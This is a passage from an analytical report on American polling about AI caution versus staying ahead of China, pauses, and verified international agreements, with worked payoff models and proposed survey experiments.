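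The wish to lead doesn't seem to be aimed at every other country. When Gallup asked how the US should develop its AI, 42% preferred working with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19% preferred a smaller group of close allies, and only 14% wanted the US to work alone. Most Americans who expressed a preference would therefore share some of the gains with friendly countries, even though most Americans also want the US to have better AI than other countries. Ratings of how important it is to lead don't distinguish people who want the US to outdo every country from people who only want to keep China from leading.

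## Polls that set AI safety against staying ahead of China

Fox News (2025) asked 1,001 registered voters which of two goals should be the top priority of American AI policy. Eighty percent chose "careful development to address potential risks and effects within the United States", and 19% chose "rapid advancement to maintain a global lead ahead of China and other nations".

The sample is better than most in this field. A Democratic and a Republican polling firm ran the survey together from 12 to 15 December, drew names at random from a national voter file, and varied the order of the two options.

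The main weakness is the wording of the options. Nobody told voters that the United States would lose its lead by developing AI carefully, so people who think careful companies would win anyway could choose that option without giving anything up. Few people will vote against the word "careful" in any case. The phrase "maintain a global lead" makes sense only to people who think the US has one, and just 12% of Americans did in the June 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center. Neither option fits someone who thinks China is ahead and badly wants the US to catch up.

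The words "within the United States" may also have attracted respondents for reasons unrelated to risk. Earlier in the same interview, 42% said Donald Trump should pay more attention to high prices, and 2% said foreign policy. Just before choosing, respondents answered questions about AI and inequality and about who should regulate AI, but none about Chinese AI.

### Caution with a price attached

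*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports an April 2026 poll of 2,702 registered voters by Change Research, the polling firm Swartz works for. A majority preferred stricter rules for AI even if that might mean ceding the lead to China. Swartz doesn't give the exact share, which could be 51% or 75%. That figure would be useful because the question mentions this possible downside, which makes caution harder to choose than in the Fox News question.

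Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats or independents. More Republicans wanted stricter rules than opposed them, but Swartz does not claim that most did. In the firm's March 2025 survey of 2,299 voters, majorities in every party supported stricter rules even if American companies became less competitive globally. Naming China may have reduced Republican support for the rules, or Republicans may have changed their minds over the year.

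Most voters in the March 2025 survey also wanted to maintain America's lead and to slow China's AI development, but a majority still put rules first when they had to choose.

In a March 2026 survey of 1,000 registered voters, paid for by Napolitan News Service (2026), 43% said that letting companies develop AI with limited regulation posed a bigger risk than imposing "strict government regulations that might allow countries like China to become the world leader". Another 33% said the strict regulations posed the bigger risk, and 23% were not sure.

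Here the two options are uneven in the other direction. The option about strict rules includes a specific bad outcome, while the one about limited regulation leaves people to imagine what could go wrong. A question about risks also differs from a question about policy, since a voter could think Chinese leadership is the worse outcome and still want strict rules because she doubts they would cause it.

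### Asking the same people twice

America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, tried something different in May 2024. The firm McLaughlin & Associates ran the survey with Gingrich360, the company of the former Republican Speaker Newt Gingrich. They asked 2,000 registered voters the same question at the beginning and at the end, and raised the subject of China in between. America's New Majority Project's *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024) gives the wording and the order:

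1. Should policy let Americans build AI "as quickly as possible", or should it "put limits on its development"?
2. Slowing AI in the US could lead to China and the Chinese Communist Party becoming the world leader. Which is the greater risk to Americans' safety, rapid development at home or China becoming the leader?
3. How much do you trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with international agreements to limit AI?
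4. "Now", which policies do you prefer? (The options were the same as at the start.)

| | At the start | After the China questions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| As quickly as possible | 19% | 33% | +14 |
| Limits on development | 66% | 50% | −16 |
| Don't know | 15% | 17% | +2 |

The report describes this as 14% of Americans changing their opinion, but 14 points is the net change. If some people moved the other way, more than 14% changed their answer. Support for limits fell by about a quarter.

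The argument about China does move people, but it is hard to say how much of the change comes from the argument itself, because the survey had no comparison group. Respondents had just been told that slowing down could put the Chinese Communist Party in front, and then asked to consider whether it keeps its promises (74% had no trust in it). When they heard the same question again, introduced by "now", some may have guessed that the pollster expected a new answer. A few who had changed their minds may have repeated their first answer to look consistent, which would bias the result in the opposite direction.

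A fair test would be inexpensive to run. A randomly chosen half of the sample would answer the China questions and then the policy question, and the other half would answer only the policy question.

Under the heading "How to use this data", America's New Majority Project tells readers that the Chinese threat can soften support for restrictions, but that rapid development is still a minority position. The project has little fondness for regulation, so its finding that 50% of respondents still wanted limits after two questions about China is fairly strong evidence that caution has support beyond the groups that campaign for it.

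The question about the greater risk is the only one of these in which the worry about China led, by 43% to 36%. In a similar 2026 question from Napolitan News Service, the worry about lax rules led by 43% to 33%. The wording could explain the reversal. The 2024 question contrasted the Chinese Communist Party with "rapid development", which sounds harmless to many people, while the 2026 question contrasted "countries like China" with companies under little regulation, and companies are not popular. But Americans also grew more worried about AI in the nearly two years between the surveys, so the change may be real.

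### Options that carry more than one idea

The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that advocates "a more cautious path" in AI development, polled 1,040 Americans in June 2024. As TIME reported, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to moving "as fast as possible to be the first country to get extremely powerful AI".

The controlled approach meant preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. That makes it a policy against China as much as a policy for safety, so people who are hawkish on China could easily choose it. In another question, 50% wanted the US to use its advantage in the race to stop *any* country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing, while 23% preferred to build powerful AI as fast as possible, outpace China and gain a decisive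 advantage. The 50% were choosing safety on the assumption that the US leads and can impose its terms. Respondents did not have to give up the US lead to choose safety in either question.

Daniel Colson, the institute's director, told TIME that voters don't see stopping AI as an option but think giving industry free rein is risky, and that most choose "mitigated AI development with guardrails" when a poll offers it. That is true of the institute's polls, but people usually favor the middle option, and the pollster decides what that option includes.

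In the institute's later surveys, the same public favours the American lead when the options change. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 71% of 1,007 likely voters put "keeping powerful AI technology out of the hands of America's enemies" and maintaining the country's strategic advantage above the freedom of AI developers to innovate, which 17% chose. In the same survey, 69% wanted the government to focus on reviewing advanced models for safety, and 19% on helping American companies develop AI quickly. Voters who care most about security and least about the convenience of AI companies would give both answers. The question about safety review came closest to setting safety against the lead, because its introduction presented speed as a way to stay ahead of foreign competitors, but it didn't say that review would make the US lose its lead. Respondents also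 supported shared safety standards with other countries by 55% to 26%, after reading the objection that adversaries such as China would carry on without restrictions.

AI Policy Institute's *Generic Toplines* (2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 2,830 likely voters that asked about two AI bills. The first would require safety tests before release, and 76% supported it and 10% opposed it after reading the objection that it would slow innovation and give government too much control. The second got 58% to 23%, after the objection that it could slow American AI and "let China get ahead". The 18-point difference in support could come from the mention of China or from the policy itself, since the second bill reduced the legal liability of companies that tested their models voluntarily, and many people dislike protecting AI companies from lawsuits. Support for the second bill hardly varied by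 party (58% of Democrats, 59% of Republicans), which suggests that the mention of China did not affect Republicans much more than Democrats.

Support for an option in a poll depends on the alternative as well as on the option itself. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a report on the June survey, gives an example. In it, 57% chose to ban new data centres from their community when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, but 38% chose the identically worded ban when the alternative was data centres with guardrails. Similarly, 80% support for careful over rapid development is weak evidence of how careful development would do against a moderate pace with strong security.

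Some headlines compare answers to separate questions. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative workers whose jobs AI threatens. More people supported guardrails than thought it important for America to lead China in technology, but respondents could endorse both.

### How far the share for caution moves

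The share choosing caution ranges from 36% to 80% in questions that all seem to ask about the same choice. The polls are harder to compare because the share of people who declined to choose also varies. Fox News recorded 1% as "don't know", while 23% told Napolitan News Service that they were not sure, presumably because that answer was on the screen. The last column of the table therefore leaves out everyone who did not pick a side.

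| Poll | What caution meant in the question | Caution | Speed, or fear of China leading | Caution among those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful development, at no stated cost | 80% | 19% | 81% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | More safety review before release | 69% | 19% | 78% |
| America's New Majority Project, May 2024, at the start | Limits on development, China not mentioned | 66% | 19% | 78% |
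| AI Policy Institute, June 2024, in TIME | Using the US advantage to enforce safety on all | 50% | 23% | 68% |
| America's New Majority Project, May 2024, at the end | Limits on development, after the China questions | 50% | 33% | 60% |
| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | Seeing lax regulation as the bigger risk | 43% | 33% | 57% |
| America's New Majority Project, May 2024, risk question | Seeing rapid development as the greater risk | 36% | 43% | 46% |

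In the three questions at the top, pollsters didn't link caution to a Chinese lead, and about four in five people who chose a side favored caution. Gallup got a similar result when it asked about safety rules and slower development without mentioning China. When pollsters told people that limits could put China ahead, the share favoring caution was lower, at 46% to 60%. Change Research's poll is an exception and hard to classify, because it told people about the downside of caution and still found a majority for it.

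This pattern is rough because the seven questions had different samples, dates and sponsors, and two asked about risks while the others asked about policy. The sponsors' political leanings don't explain it, though. The highest figure comes from Fox News, and the lowest comes from a conservative project that found 78% support for limits in the same interview. The polls suggest that a comfortable majority of Americans lean towards caution, and that about a fifth of them would reconsider if they believed caution would give China the lead in AI.

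### Party and age

In 2024 the parties hardly differed. America's New Majority Project found that 66% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats favoured limits on AI at the start of its poll, and 50% of each did at the end. Support for speed rose from 19% to 35% among Republicans, 24% to 36% among Democrats and 14% to 26% among independents, so the argument about China persuaded some people in all three groups.

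By June 2026 a partisan gap had appeared, with 74% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans choosing safety review. Fox News also reported that Republicans were more inclined than Democrats to move ahead quickly, although majorities of every group wanted a careful approach. Donald Trump returned to office between the two dates and began describing AI as a race, which may have changed his voters' views. The wording of the safety review question may also have contributed, since it attributed the case for speed to "leaders in the executive branch", and many Republicans will side with their own administration.

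One poll takes party loyalty out of the choice by attributing each side to a Trump official. The *National Tracking Poll* (2026), commissioned by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that favours AI safeguards, asked 750 Republican voters to pick between two quotations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's promise to "make sure that things stay safe" was chosen by 71%, and former White House AI adviser David Sacks's wish to "let the private sector cook" by 12%. The question did not mention China, though, and respondents had just read that Trump himself wanted safeguards on advanced AI.

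The 2024 survey's questions about China made older voters much more likely to want AI as quickly as possible but hardly changed the views of the youngest. At the start, 34% of Generation Z and 14% of baby boomers and older wanted this. By the end, the figures were 35% and 30%. The difference makes sense given that 49% of the older group and 23% of the younger saw Chinese leadership as the greater risk.

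Yet in December 2025 Fox News found voters under 30 more inclined to caution than voters over 65. The share of under-30s who were extremely or very concerned about AI had risen by 13 points since 2023, so some of the change could be real. Differences in sample quality may also explain it. In the 2024 survey, which McLaughlin & Associates ran online, 16% of Generation Z said they had a great deal of trust in the Chinese Communist Party, compared with 1% of the older group. Some of those young respondents were probably clicking at random, which would push any answer towards an even split. Fox News drew its respondents from the voter file and interviewed most of them by telephone.

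### Race or caution as a calculation

Even a perfectly worded question of this kind would not measure how much people care about beating China. Suppose, for example, that racing gives the United States a payoff of 10 and China 6 if all goes well, but with probability p it ends in a disaster in which each country loses 100. Caution gives each country 8 for certain.

Under Grieco's formula, a successful race is worth 10 + 4k to an American, because the US ends up 4 ahead. The disaster is worth −100 whatever the value of k, because both countries lose the same amount and the gap between them is zero. Caution is worth 8, again whatever the value of k. Racing is the better choice when

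(1 − p)(10 + 4k) − 100p > 8

which simplifies to

p < (2 + 4k) / (110 + 4k).

A person with a k of zero should race only if the risk of disaster is below 2/110, or 1.8%. With a k of 1 the limit is 5.3%, and with a k of 3 it is 11.5%.

Change Research described a harsher choice, in which the US might lose its lead by being cautious. If we represent this as caution giving the US 6 and China 10, caution is worth 6 − 4k, and racing is the better choice when p is below (4 + 8k)/(110 + 4k).

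| Sensitivity k | Highest risk worth running if caution keeps the countries level | Highest risk worth running if caution puts China ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 3.6% |
| 1 | 5.3% | 10.5% |
| 3 | 11.5% | 23.0% |

Two voters might both choose caution when it keeps the countries level. The first doesn't care about the gap with China and thinks the risk of disaster is 2%. The second cares a great deal about the gap, with a k of 3, and thinks the risk is 15%. A pollster would count both as people who put safety above beating China. But if both were convinced that the true risk was 5%, the first would still choose caution and the second would race.

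A vote for caution can therefore come from a low k or a high perceived p. Someone who puts the risk at 10% needs a k above 2.5 to favour racing, and someone who puts it at 20% needs a k above 6.25, so people who think disaster is fairly likely will choose caution even if they feel strongly competitive towards China. Many Americans do seem worried. In the June 2026 survey, 84% agreed that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of more powerful AI and that Congress should address it. But people might call a risk of 1% or 50% serious, and the statement also asked them to endorse action by Congress.

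Choosing caution in the harsher version is better evidence of a low k, because it means accepting second place. It still isn't proof, since a perceived risk of 11% is enough for someone with a k of 1 to choose caution.

The limits are different for people who dislike falling behind but get no pleasure from being ahead, the pattern that best fits the 2018 trade experiment. They value a successful race at only 10, so when caution keeps the countries level their limit is 1.8%, however much they dislike falling behind. When caution puts China ahead, the limit rises to 7.3% for a dislike of 1 and 14.5% for a dislike of 3. If many Americans feel this way, it would explain why caution gets so much support in polls until a pollster mentions that China might take the lead.

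The numbers are invented, and the results depend on them. If the disaster costs 1,000 instead of 100, the limits in the middle column of the table fall to 0.2%, 0.6% and 1.4%. Caution also has risks, so the relevant figure is roughly the *extra* risk from racing, which depends on what China does. If China raced regardless and disaster were just as likely either way, American caution would not reduce the risk, and everyone with a k of zero or more should prefer to race. Apart from the objection to shared standards, none of the questions above specified what China would do, so respondents had to guess.

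### A question that would separate the two

Telling people that racing is perfectly safe would not reveal their k. In the example, racing also gives Americans more (10 instead of 8), so with no risk everybody should choose it. To reveal k, a poll has to describe a choice in which staying ahead means giving something up.

A pollster could ask people to choose between two approaches to AI, and to assume that both are equally safe. One puts the United States ahead of China in AI, and raises the average American household's income by $700 a year and the average Chinese household's by $300. The other leaves the two countries level, and raises both by $800. Under Grieco's formula, with income in hundreds of dollars, the first is worth 7 + 4k and the second 8, so anybody who chooses the first has a k above 1/4. Fear of an accident can't influence the choice if respondents accept the premise. Changing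 the $700 to $600 or $400 for other randomly chosen groups would show how much income people would give up for the lead.

A separate experiment should test whether perceived risk drives support for caution. Pollsters would randomly assign respondents to read that experts put the extra chance of a disaster from racing at 1 in 1,000, 1 in 50 or 1 in 10, and keep everything else the same. If support for caution hardly differed between the groups, risk would not be driving it. If support rose steeply with the stated risk, many of the people who now choose careful development over a lead might favor racing if they thought the risk was lower. Some respondents won't believe the figure they read, so pollsters should ask for their own estimates afterwards.

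## Support for an AI pause or an agreement with China

Americans who tell a pollster that AI should slow down may want the United States to slow down alone, pause alone, slow down or pause together with China, or sign a binding agreement with China that includes checks to expose cheating.

Whether China also slows down matters most to people who care about relative gains. Suppose a slowdown lowers a country's payoff by 2. If only the United States slows down, the policy is worth −2 − 2k under Grieco's formula, where k is the weight a person puts on relative gains. If both countries slow down, the gap between them stays the same and the policy is worth −2 whatever the value of k. A person with a k of 1 therefore finds slowing down alone twice as bad as slowing down together. Support for restraint should then rise when China takes part, but pollsters have often asked about restraint in general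 and hardly ever about restraint that China shares.

### Slowing down alone

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll released on 30 September, asked Americans specifically about AI companies in the US. Thirty percent wanted the companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Another 14% preferred the current pace and 5% a faster one, according to a report on the poll by the Egyptian news site El Balad, *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

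In the same poll, 69% said it was important for the US to keep competing with China in AI. Since 77% wanted American companies to slow down or stop, at least 46% held both views.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same combination of views in a CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults conducted two weeks earlier, from 16 to 18 September. Respondents generally wanted to slow AI down, and very few wanted to stop it completely. Yet most also thought that the US needs to develop AI faster than China. CBS gives no percentages for these results, so it is unknown how many respondents held both views.

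Both wishes can come true only if the US slows down and China still moves more slowly. Some respondents may have assumed that China would slow down too, or that the US had a large enough lead to slow down alone, though few Americans think it has one. Others probably judged each question on its own. A follow-up question asking what the US should do if China does not slow down would have distinguished these groups.

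The 30% in Quinnipiac's poll supported pausing only powerful AI systems, and only until somebody had evaluated their safety. The "very few" in the CBS poll wanted to stop AI altogether, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

Support for slowing down is much lower when the question mentions the risk of falling behind. In the September 2026 Politico poll that Goddard summarises, 63% said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk. Trump voters in particular prioritised keeping the lead.

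Even someone with a k of zero can believe that AI could destroy humanity and still reasonably refuse to slow down, if she expects China to race regardless.

Other people would hold back whatever China did. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the pollsters behind the AP-NORC survey that she didn't accept the argument "they're doing it, so we have to do it", the Los Angeles Times reports. The polls can't show how many Americans agree with her. Swartz reports that Change Research found a majority for stricter rules even at the risk of ceding the lead, which suggests that many do. The Politico result suggests that the share is closer to half than to three-quarters.

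### Pausing alone

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, brought the idea of a pause to the public with an open letter. It asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. YouGov soon found that 58% to 61% of Americans supported a six-month pause, depending on the wording. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, reworded the question and found 51% support. Because the letter was addressed to every lab, respondents could easily have imagined Chinese labs stopping too, so these figures may not measure support for a pause by American labs alone.

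More recent polls have asked about tougher proposals. Future of Life Institute polling found that 64% of adults favoured an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. In September 2026 the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill by two progressive members of Congress that would permanently ban superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI until a new federal regulator had set safety rules. The news site Common Dreams reports that 68% were in favour, including 63% of Republicans.

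The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey is more revealing because it compared the same ban with two different alternatives. AIPI's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), the survey's full tables, describes the ban as making it illegal "for the time being" to build AI systems more powerful than today's, until further research proves they would be safe.

| Poll | Proposal | Alternative | For the pause | Against |
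|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | Six-month pause | Oppose it | 58–61% | – |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | Pause, reworded question | Oppose it | 51% | – |
| Future of Life Institute | Immediate pause until proven safe | – | 64% | – |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | Oppose the bill | 68% | 25% |
| AIPI, June 2026 | Ban on more powerful AI until proven safe | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
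| AIPI, June 2026 | The same ban | Mandatory safety measures | 21% | 66% |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Stop until safety can be evaluated | Slow down, same pace or faster | 30% | 66% |

The final row's 66% combines the three other options, and most of those people wanted to slow down.

When the only alternative was no regulation, 63% of the institute's voters chose the ban. When the alternative was mandatory safety measures for companies, 21% did. At least 42% of all voters, two-thirds of the ban's supporters, must have dropped the ban when offered the milder option. Support for the ban fell from 56% to 18% among Republicans and from 73% to 26% among Democrats.

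A majority of Americans back a pause when the alternative is doing nothing, but only about a fifth to a third want one when they can choose a softer restriction. The 63% that advocates quote and the 21% that opponents quote are both real survey results, but the lower figure is the better guide to how a pause would fare against other bills, because Congress will also have milder options.

A pause that starts only when a set condition is met might be more popular. In the same survey, 82% agreed with something close to this, that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. Republicans agreed as often as Democrats. But the pollsters mentioned no drawbacks or alternatives, and people tend to agree with statements in polls, so 82% probably greatly overstates support for an actual law.

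Distrust of AI companies seems to increase support for both slowdowns and bans. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025), which analysed a nationally representative survey from 2023, found that people who trusted AI companies were less inclined to support restrictions, while people who trusted the government were more inclined to. Quinnipiac University found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. If distrust is why many people want a pause, they may not have thought about China at all.

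Neither of the institute's questions about a ban mentions China. An American law would bind companies in the US but not Chinese ones, and a sentence pointing this out would probably reduce support for the ban. In the 2024 poll by America's New Majority Project, support fell 16 points after the questions about China, which may overstate the effect.

### Slowing down together

The closest thing to a test of joint restraint is an experiment from 2018 that researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University, published in January 2019. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes the design. All respondents read that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, with the US and China investing billions in surveillance, autonomous weapons and cyber operations. A comparison group read nothing more. Three other groups each read a short news article:

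- The US should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a senior official of the National Security Council.
- The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

All respondents then rated their agreement with two statements. One was that the US should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the US should make a serious effort to cooperate with China to prevent such a race, even if this meant losing some American advantages.

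On average, Americans weakly agreed with both cooperating with China and investing more in military AI. Answers to the two questions were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), and 29% of those who favoured cooperation also favoured the military investment. GovAI concludes that many people don't see the two policies as mutually exclusive, which fits the CBS and Quinnipiac results from eight years later.

Many governments have armed while negotiating, so people who agreed with both statements weren't necessarily confused. But the near-zero correlation could also mean that respondents had no settled views on a subject few had considered in 2018.

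Only the article with Musk's warning had a significant effect. It lowered agreement with military investment by 27% but did not significantly raise agreement with cooperation. GovAI suggests that messages about the dangers of a race work better when they explain that arming conflicts with cooperating, although the Musk article doesn't seem to have made that point more clearly than the Hawking one.

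The result could also be due to chance. The researchers tested three articles on two statements, which makes six comparisons. Even if none of the articles had any effect, there would be about a one in four chance that at least one comparison would look significant at the 5% level (treating the comparisons as independent). The Hawking article carried the same warning about war and changed nothing, which makes it harder to attribute the result to the warning itself.

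In GovAI's experiment, the article about staying ahead of China did not increase support for military AI, whereas the China questions in the 2024 poll were followed by a large shift towards favouring speed. But the comparison group in the experiment had also read about a race with China and may already have been thinking about it. American opinion of China was also much friendlier in 2018.

The cooperation statement combined joint research between American and Chinese labs with common safety standards. Joint research may help China catch up, while common standards restrict both sides, so someone who cares about the gap with China might well accept the standards but reject the research. Neither is a pause, and no pollster seems to have asked Americans whether they would support one if China paused as well.

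#### International rules without named members

Polls about international rules for AI are more common, but they leave China's role vague or omit China. For example, 55% supported shared safety standards when the institute asked about them in June 2026. The argument in favour included the phrase "coordinating with allies", so anyone who accepted both this argument and the objection about China was choosing limits that China would not share.

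Seen this way, 55% support is fairly strong. Republicans supported the standards by 49% to 33%, Democrats by 55% to 28% and independents by 60% to 16%. But "shared safety standards" sound like much less of a sacrifice than a slowdown, and the question compares them to aviation safety, which makes them sound routine.

Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, used RAND's spring 2025 survey to ask whom Americans would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who chose an institution, more than half picked a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business. Sargent and colleagues find this striking because the same respondents had rated American leadership as very important and Chinese leadership as very worrying.

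Their statistical model estimates how each attitude changes the odds of choosing an institution rather than "none of the above", holding age, sex, income and the other attitudes fixed. Each extra point of concern about Chinese dominance, on a scale from 0 to 10, raised the odds of choosing the US government by about 14% and left the odds of choosing a multinational partnership roughly unchanged. Each extra point of importance given to monitoring AI raised the odds of choosing a multinational partnership by about 23%.

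The term "multinational partnership" is also unclear about which nations are included. Many respondents may have imagined the US running AI with Britain, Japan and Germany, similar to the broad coalition of allies that 42% of Gallup's respondents preferred to work with.

#### A conjoint on AI rules

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment with 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,012 Americans. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing and in war. The proposals differed in whether they aimed to protect safety or promote innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international.

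Across all countries, people chose the safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than the innovation ones. They also favoured international rules over national ones, by about a quarter of that margin. People in the United States clearly preferred safety but had no clear preference between national and international rules.

Some Americans may strongly want international rules while others strongly resist them, so the American result does not necessarily show general opposition to such rules. Across the seven countries, people who said their country should cooperate with others even if it lost some sovereignty preferred international rules more strongly.

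Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that Americans and Chinese are less willing to support international governance because their countries dominate AI, citing research on trade and the environment where opinion follows a country's competitive position. That would be a concern with relative gains. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. Because it did not vary which countries would take part, it can't show whether Americans would like international rules more if the rules bound China, or less if China helped write them.

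### Evidence from climate policy

Climate researchers have varied what other countries do in their experiments, which the AI experiments have not done. *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (Tingley and Tomz, 2014) studied opinion in the United States and 25 other countries and found little enthusiasm for conditional cooperation, the willingness to accept a limit if, and only if, the other side accepts it too. People's views on whether their own country should burn less fossil fuel depended only weakly on whether others did so. They supported punishing polluters through other means, such as economic sanctions and public shaming, much more strongly, especially if the polluter was breaking a treaty.

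Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve showed people in the United States, Britain, France and Germany pairs of climate agreements in a conjoint experiment, published in 2013 as *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design*. Support was higher for agreements that cost households less, shared the costs fairly, included more countries and imposed a small sanction on countries that missed their targets.

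Liam Beiser-McGrath and Thomas Bernauer have found evidence both for and against the view that public support for climate policy depends on what other countries do. In *Commitment failures are unlikely to undermine public support for the Paris agreement* (2019), a study of Americans and Chinese, support for the agreement fell little when other countries failed to keep their climate promises. In *Could revenue recycling make effective carbon taxation politically feasible?* (2019), a study of Americans and Germans, majorities accepted fairly high carbon taxes only if other industrialised countries adopted similar ones.

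The studies disagree partly because they asked different questions. Whether a country should act on climate change is partly a moral question, and people may answer it without considering what other countries do. A tax costs people money, and it also puts local firms at a disadvantage if foreign competitors don't pay it. This suggests that other countries' behaviour matters more to people as the cost becomes more concrete. However, this is an inference from studies with different samples and designs, and no single experiment shows it.

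China's actions should matter more for AI than for the climate, for three reasons. First, each ton of carbon that Americans don't emit reduces warming even if China's emissions rise, but not building a dangerous AI system offers little protection if a Chinese company builds it and the danger can spread across borders. Second, a rival that keeps developing AI may get better weapons, while one that keeps burning coal gets somewhat cheaper energy. Third, Americans had argued about the climate for decades before these experiments, so many have fixed party positions on it, while their views on AI still change a good deal with the wording of the question.

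However, people who see AI mainly as a threat to jobs, or as a product of companies they don't trust, would get most of the benefit of an American slowdown whatever China does. About 8 in 10 Americans want the government to protect workers from AI. Among people with these concerns, the climate finding that support depends only weakly on what other countries do may carry over quite well.

The finding on punishment is the most likely to apply to an AI agreement, since Americans already support such measures. In the institute's June survey, 64% favoured restrictions on sharing AI software and hardware with China, Russia and other adversaries, and 16% opposed them. An agreement that let the US tighten those restrictions if China broke its promise would combine two things people like. Nobody has tested whether it would be more popular than an agreement without such a threat.

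### A binding agreement with checks

In the 2024 poll by America's New Majority Project, only 4% of Americans placed a great deal of trust in the Chinese Communist Party to comply with international agreements to limit AI. Distrust was at 82% among Republicans and 66% among Democrats. The answers were probably harsher because the question named the Communist Party rather than China and followed one about the danger of Chinese leadership. Still, milder wording is unlikely to have raised the 4% to a majority.

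In GovAI's 2018 survey, Americans on average put the likelihood that the US and China could cooperate at 48% for making AI systems share human values and 40% for preventing AI surveillance that violates civil liberties.

Distrust is a reason to want inspections and doesn't by itself rule out an agreement. Arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow relied on inspections and satellites because neither side trusted the other. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival, make verification a key part of their proposed AI agreement for the same reason. Washington and Beijing would lead a group of countries that limits large AI training runs and dangerous research, while people keep access to current AI applications.

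#### How much checking could change

The previous section's invented payoffs show how distrust and rivalry interact. Racing gives the US 10 and China 6 if it goes well, and an agreement that both sides keep gives each country 8. Suppose racing carries a 10% risk of disaster, in which each country loses 100. If China cheats on the agreement, it ends up ahead by 10 to 6, and the 10% risk remains because China is still racing.

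An American with a k of 1 values racing at 0.9 × 14 − 10 = 2.6, an agreement that China keeps at 8, and one that China secretly breaks at 0.9 × 2 − 10 = −8.2. If q is the chance that China cheats, she should sign when 8(1 − q) − 8.2q is greater than 2.6, which means when q is below one third.

Inspections change the calculation. Suppose they catch nine out of ten violations early enough for the US to resume racing as if it had never stopped.

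| Sensitivity k | Highest chance of cheating she can accept without inspections | With inspections that catch 9 in 10 violations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 96% |
| 1 | 33% | 83% |
| 2 | 9% | 50% |
| 3 | Refuses any agreement | Refuses any agreement |

Inspections help most in the middle of the table. Someone with a k of 1 who thinks China is more likely than not to cheat, say 60% likely, would refuse an agreement without inspections but accept one with them. Someone with a k of 3 prefers racing even to an agreement that China keeps perfectly, so inspections would not change her mind. Someone with a k of zero would sign without inspections unless she was fairly sure that China would cheat.

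All this assumes that she puts the risk of disaster at 10%. At 2%, a person with a k of 1 prefers racing even to an agreement that China is certain to honour. It also assumes that she trusts the inspections. It is harder to explain to a voter how inspectors would notice a secret AI training run than how they count missiles in a silo, and if a violation took six months to discover, the US might already have lost its lead.

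#### What the polls offer so far

The closest poll on a binding agreement with checks is about weapons. The Center for International and Security Studies at Maryland (CISSM) asked Americans about a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, and an international agency to enforce it. Respondents first rated arguments on both sides. Between 60% and 64% found the arguments against the treaty convincing, including that the US would bind itself and its allies while enemies might gain the upper hand. Between 74% and 81% found the arguments in favour convincing. Respondents then gave their verdict, and 74% favoured the treaty, with no significant difference between the parties.

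This is better evidence than an ordinary approval question, because respondents had considered the main objection, the risk of falling behind. At least 34% must have found that objection convincing and supported the treaty anyway. The result also fits Gallup's finding that Americans oppose building such weapons until they hear that other countries have them, since a treaty promises to keep others from getting them.

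But banning a type of weapon that many people find repellent is easier to support than limiting a technology that may also cure diseases. Everyone in the poll also read about the same treaty with the same enforcement agency, so the results don't show whether the agency increased support, or by how much. No published experiment seems to vary the inspections in an AI agreement.

Such an experiment would be simple to run. Respondents would be randomly assigned to four groups, all of which would read that the US is considering a two-year pause on training more powerful AI. One group would also read that China would not take part, another that China had promised to pause too, and a third that China had agreed to inspections of its data centres. The fourth would read nothing about China, like respondents in most existing polls. Reliably detecting a 7-point difference between two groups would take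 about 770 people in each, or some 3,100 in all, which is a normal size for an academic survey.

The difference between the first two groups would measure conditional cooperation, and the difference between the second and third would show what inspections add to a promise. Comparing the fourth group with the others would help show what Americans assume about China when a poll question about a pause doesn't mention it.

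## Opinion in China and other countries

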